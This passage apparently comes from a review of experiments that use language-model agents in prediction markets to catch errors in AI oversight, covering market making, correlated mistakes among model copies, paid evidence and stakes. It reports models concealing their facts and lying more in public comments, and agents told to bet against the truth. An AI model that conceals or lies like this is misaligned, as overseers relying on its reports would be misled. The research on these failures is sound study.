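More capable teams did better on average in January, mainly because they made fewer very large errors. Capability reduced the errors in the worst fifth of markets but made no measurable difference to the error of the median market. The April results show the same pattern at the hardest level. The share of markets that ended more than 90 cents from the truth fell from 30.3% across all January teams to 10.4% in April, while the share that ended within 10 cents of 50 cents rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. The stronger models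 mostly hedged where the weaker ones had been confidently wrong. Models released since April may reason further, but these results give no sign that greater capability was helping at this level.

The January traders also lost money. If they had all traded as the theory predicts, the operator would have paid each of them an average of £25 per market. Instead, each lost an average of £46, so the three together paid the operator £138. Of the eight models, only Gemini 3 Flash made a profit. The operator would save money but get worse prices, and a company that owned such agents would probably withdraw them.

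Letting the traders post public comments did not improve the prices. The models' private notes averaged 84 words and their public comments 40, and they often left their own facts out of the comments. They were most open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end, even when the market continued afterwards. Galanis then ran another 1,728 markets in which the prompt summarised the earlier results. Prices did not improve, and the models concealed and lied more.

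The failure would be harder to notice if the outcomes were rare, which none in this experiment were. Suppose a claim is wrong only if three modules all contain an unusual feature, and each module has a 10% chance of containing it. This has the same structure as the hard level. Three traders each examine a different module and find the feature, so the claim is certainly wrong. A trader who ignores what the others' trades imply would put the chance of an error at 1% and set the price at 99 cents. With a price of 50 cents, the operator can at least tell that the traders haven't settled the question.

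### Arguing over a prediction

*From Competition to Coordination* tests a simplified form of Hubinger's scheme on 16 models from three families, using five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The same model plays both the market maker, which predicts, and the trader, which argues. The market maker gives an answer, its reasons and a probability, then answers again after each of the trader's arguments. The process stops when the last three probabilities are within 20 percentage points of one another, or after ten answers.

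The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the final answer was than the first, averaged over the models in each family.

| Questions | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Scruples (everyday dilemmas) | 1.2 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| ETHICS, moral common sense | 1.8 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −1.0 | 10.0 | −0.9 |

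Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. Qwen3 8B gained 11 to 18 points on every question set, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five. Arguments made the answers worse in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, and 20 of those involved GPT or Llama models. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most. The paper's explanation is that they reason well enough to use the arguments and are still uncertain enough to change their answers, while the largest models start with fewer mistakes to correct.

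The experiment leaves out the incentives that Hubinger's scheme depends on. Neither model is trained or has anything at stake, and the market maker gives the final verdict instead of a human. The experiment also assumes good faith and uses only questions with two possible answers. Holmes's earlier toy version, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, also omitted the training.

The gains are also net figures (mistakes corrected minus mistakes introduced), and that balance changes when errors are rare. Suppose the arguments reverse half of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. If 40% of answers start out wrong, accuracy rises from 60% to 79.4%. In the batch of 10,000 claims with 100 errors, the same arguments would correct 50 errors and introduce 99.

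The stopping rule is also too coarse for rare errors. If the market maker's probability that a claim is correct fell from 99% to 90% and then to 80%, the process would stop there, even though the estimated chance of an error had gone from 1% to 20% and was still rising.

### Many copies of one model

Agents built on the same model tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so paying more of them may not catch many more errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran LMSR markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers. The correlation between two copies' mistakes averaged 0.70, where 0 means they erred independently and 1 means they always erred together.

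A formula from survey research converts this correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. For N agents whose mistakes have correlation ρ, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.70, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and so are a thousand, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of agents grows. The figure for 1,000 is an extrapolation, since Begin and colleagues ran markets with up to 40 agents, but their results fit the formula over the range they tested. Markets with 5 to 40 agents were right 66–70% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70%.

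Much of the correlation seems to come from preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models rate highly. After this step, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one series of 8-billion-parameter models and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version. Models from different developers had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters. Ten copies of Llama given different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, were equivalent to almost as many, 2.05. The correlation may be lower on other kinds of work, because these figures come from TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen to expose misconceptions that many models pick up from the same text.

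Suppose an operator uses the earlier $1 examination, which catches 90% of errors. After one examination of the whole batch, 9,811 claims have passed, including ten of the 100 errors. The operator then pays for a second examination of those claims. If each examination misses 10% of errors, the chance that both miss a given error is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9, where ρ is the correlation between their misses.

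| Correlation between misses | Extra errors found | Cost per extra error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9 | $1,090 |
| 0.40 (different models) | 5.4 | $1,817 |
| 0.70 (copies of one model) | 2.7 | $3,634 |

Nobody has shown that missed bugs are as strongly correlated as mistakes on TruthfulQA, but any correlation is a reason to use a different model for the second review. It is also a reason not to pay every successful challenger, since twenty copies of one model could each be paid for what is effectively a single check.

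An LMSR doesn't pay twice for the same opinion, but its price can still mislead people if copies of a model treat one another's purchases as fresh evidence. In Begin and colleagues' markets, a fixed rule made each agent bet more the further its stated confidence was above the price. The agents stated confidence of 90–100% whether or not they were usually right. A high price in such a market may come from ten accounts betting on the same opinion.

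The experiment also included agents told to work out the truth and bet against it. With one such agent and nine honest ones, the market was right 67.6% of the time and a debate among the same agents 74.0%. With nine dishonest agents and one honest one, the market was right 59.6% of the time and the debate 44.0%. Trading seems to limit the damage when most participants are dishonest, although 59.6% is not much better than chance.

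### Paying for reports or for new evidence

The agents in these markets started with all the evidence they would get. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a sponsor who has to buy evidence. Each simulated world has up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset will come out within 12 days. The sponsor divides a fixed budget between a monitor that looks for evidence, an LMSR market maker and a reviewer who settles the contracts. News outlets often repeat a story without adding anything new.

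When the sponsor paid the monitor for every report, the monitor also posted repeated reports. The reviewer used up effort on them and settled an average of 2.22 contracts per simulated world wrongly. When the sponsor paid only for new evidence, the average fell to 0.80. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows largely from how they built the simulation, but it quantifies a problem that curl's maintainers had with real reports.

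The simulation also shows that the value of evidence depends on the rest of the market, because evidence helps little if nobody can place a large enough bet on it. On the researchers' scale, which rewards accurate prices and penalises wrong settlements, making the evidence ideal added only 0.09 when nothing else had improved, but 0.33 once the other parts of the market were ideal. Making liquidity ideal added 0.37 when it was improved first and nothing when it was improved last.

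Choosing all the parts together raised the score by 79%, from 2.62 to 4.69, compared with letting each part pursue its own aim. The gain came mainly from a rule that collected orders and filled them all at one price, which stopped fast agents from trading ahead of slow participants. The researchers had expected the gain to come from coordinating the monitor with the reviewer, but it did not.

In six of the worlds, two Claude models read the news and made the forecasts. Repeated news barely changed their accuracy, although the simulation had assumed that weaker agents would count each repeat as separate evidence. How the sponsor paid for evidence still affected who profited. When the sponsor paid for new evidence, traders represented by Claude Sonnet earned an average of 12.5 more per world than those represented by the weaker Claude Haiku. When it paid per report, the gap was 2.9, too small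 to distinguish from chance.

The contracts were about equally likely to pay out or not, so the simulation doesn't cover rare errors. It also shows the sponsor which reports are repeats, information that an operator checking code wouldn't have. If several copies of one model each submit a clean test log, the logs may look like separate evidence but add little to the first.

### Stakes as a sign of confidence

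*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the case where errors are rare. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, and three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) predicted whether each answer was correct. In half of the 18 runs, the predictors also bet on each prediction at even odds, staking between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins from a starting balance of a million.

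Betting made little difference to accuracy, which was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a gap that could be due to chance. But the size of a stake was a good indicator of how likely the prediction was to be right.

| Stake, in coins | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

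An operator could use stakes like these to decide which claims to examine first. But larger bets may have been right more often partly because of when they were placed. The predictors received the results after every 25 questions, and their accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the four rounds. Their balances grew almost sevenfold over the same period, so they could place the largest bets mostly in the later rounds, when they were predicting better.

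Four of the six answering models were wrong only 3–10% of the time, making 23 errors in 400 answers. In six of the nine runs with stakes, the predictor bet that all 400 answers were correct, missing every error. Without stakes, this happened in only two of nine runs. The predictors had little reason to bet against an answer. They saw the questions and a short description of each model but not its answers, so they couldn't check them. At even odds, betting against an answer is profitable on average only if the answer is more likely than not to be wrong. A predictor who saw a 20% chance of an error could express that doubt only by making a smaller bet on "correct". At a market price of 94 cents for "correct", the same predictor could have bet against the answer and expected to make 14 cents per contract.

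Disagreeing without good evidence was also a losing strategy. Predictions about the three strong models that Todasco classed as current were right 91.6% of the time without stakes and 91.2% with them. Always predicting "correct" would have scored 93.3%.

None of the studies described here charged agents for examining claims when 5% or fewer were wrong. Errors were also common in Agarwal and colleagues' training experiment. Researchers could test how agents behave when errors are rare by counting how many claims they pay to open, which would not require thousands of errors. If an examination costs $1 and the agent knows that 1% of claims are wrong, the formulas predict that it will open no claims for a $50 bounty and all of them for a $200 bounty. A few hundred claims would be enough to show whether language models do this, or whether they keep examining claims at a loss because their training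 has made them diligent.
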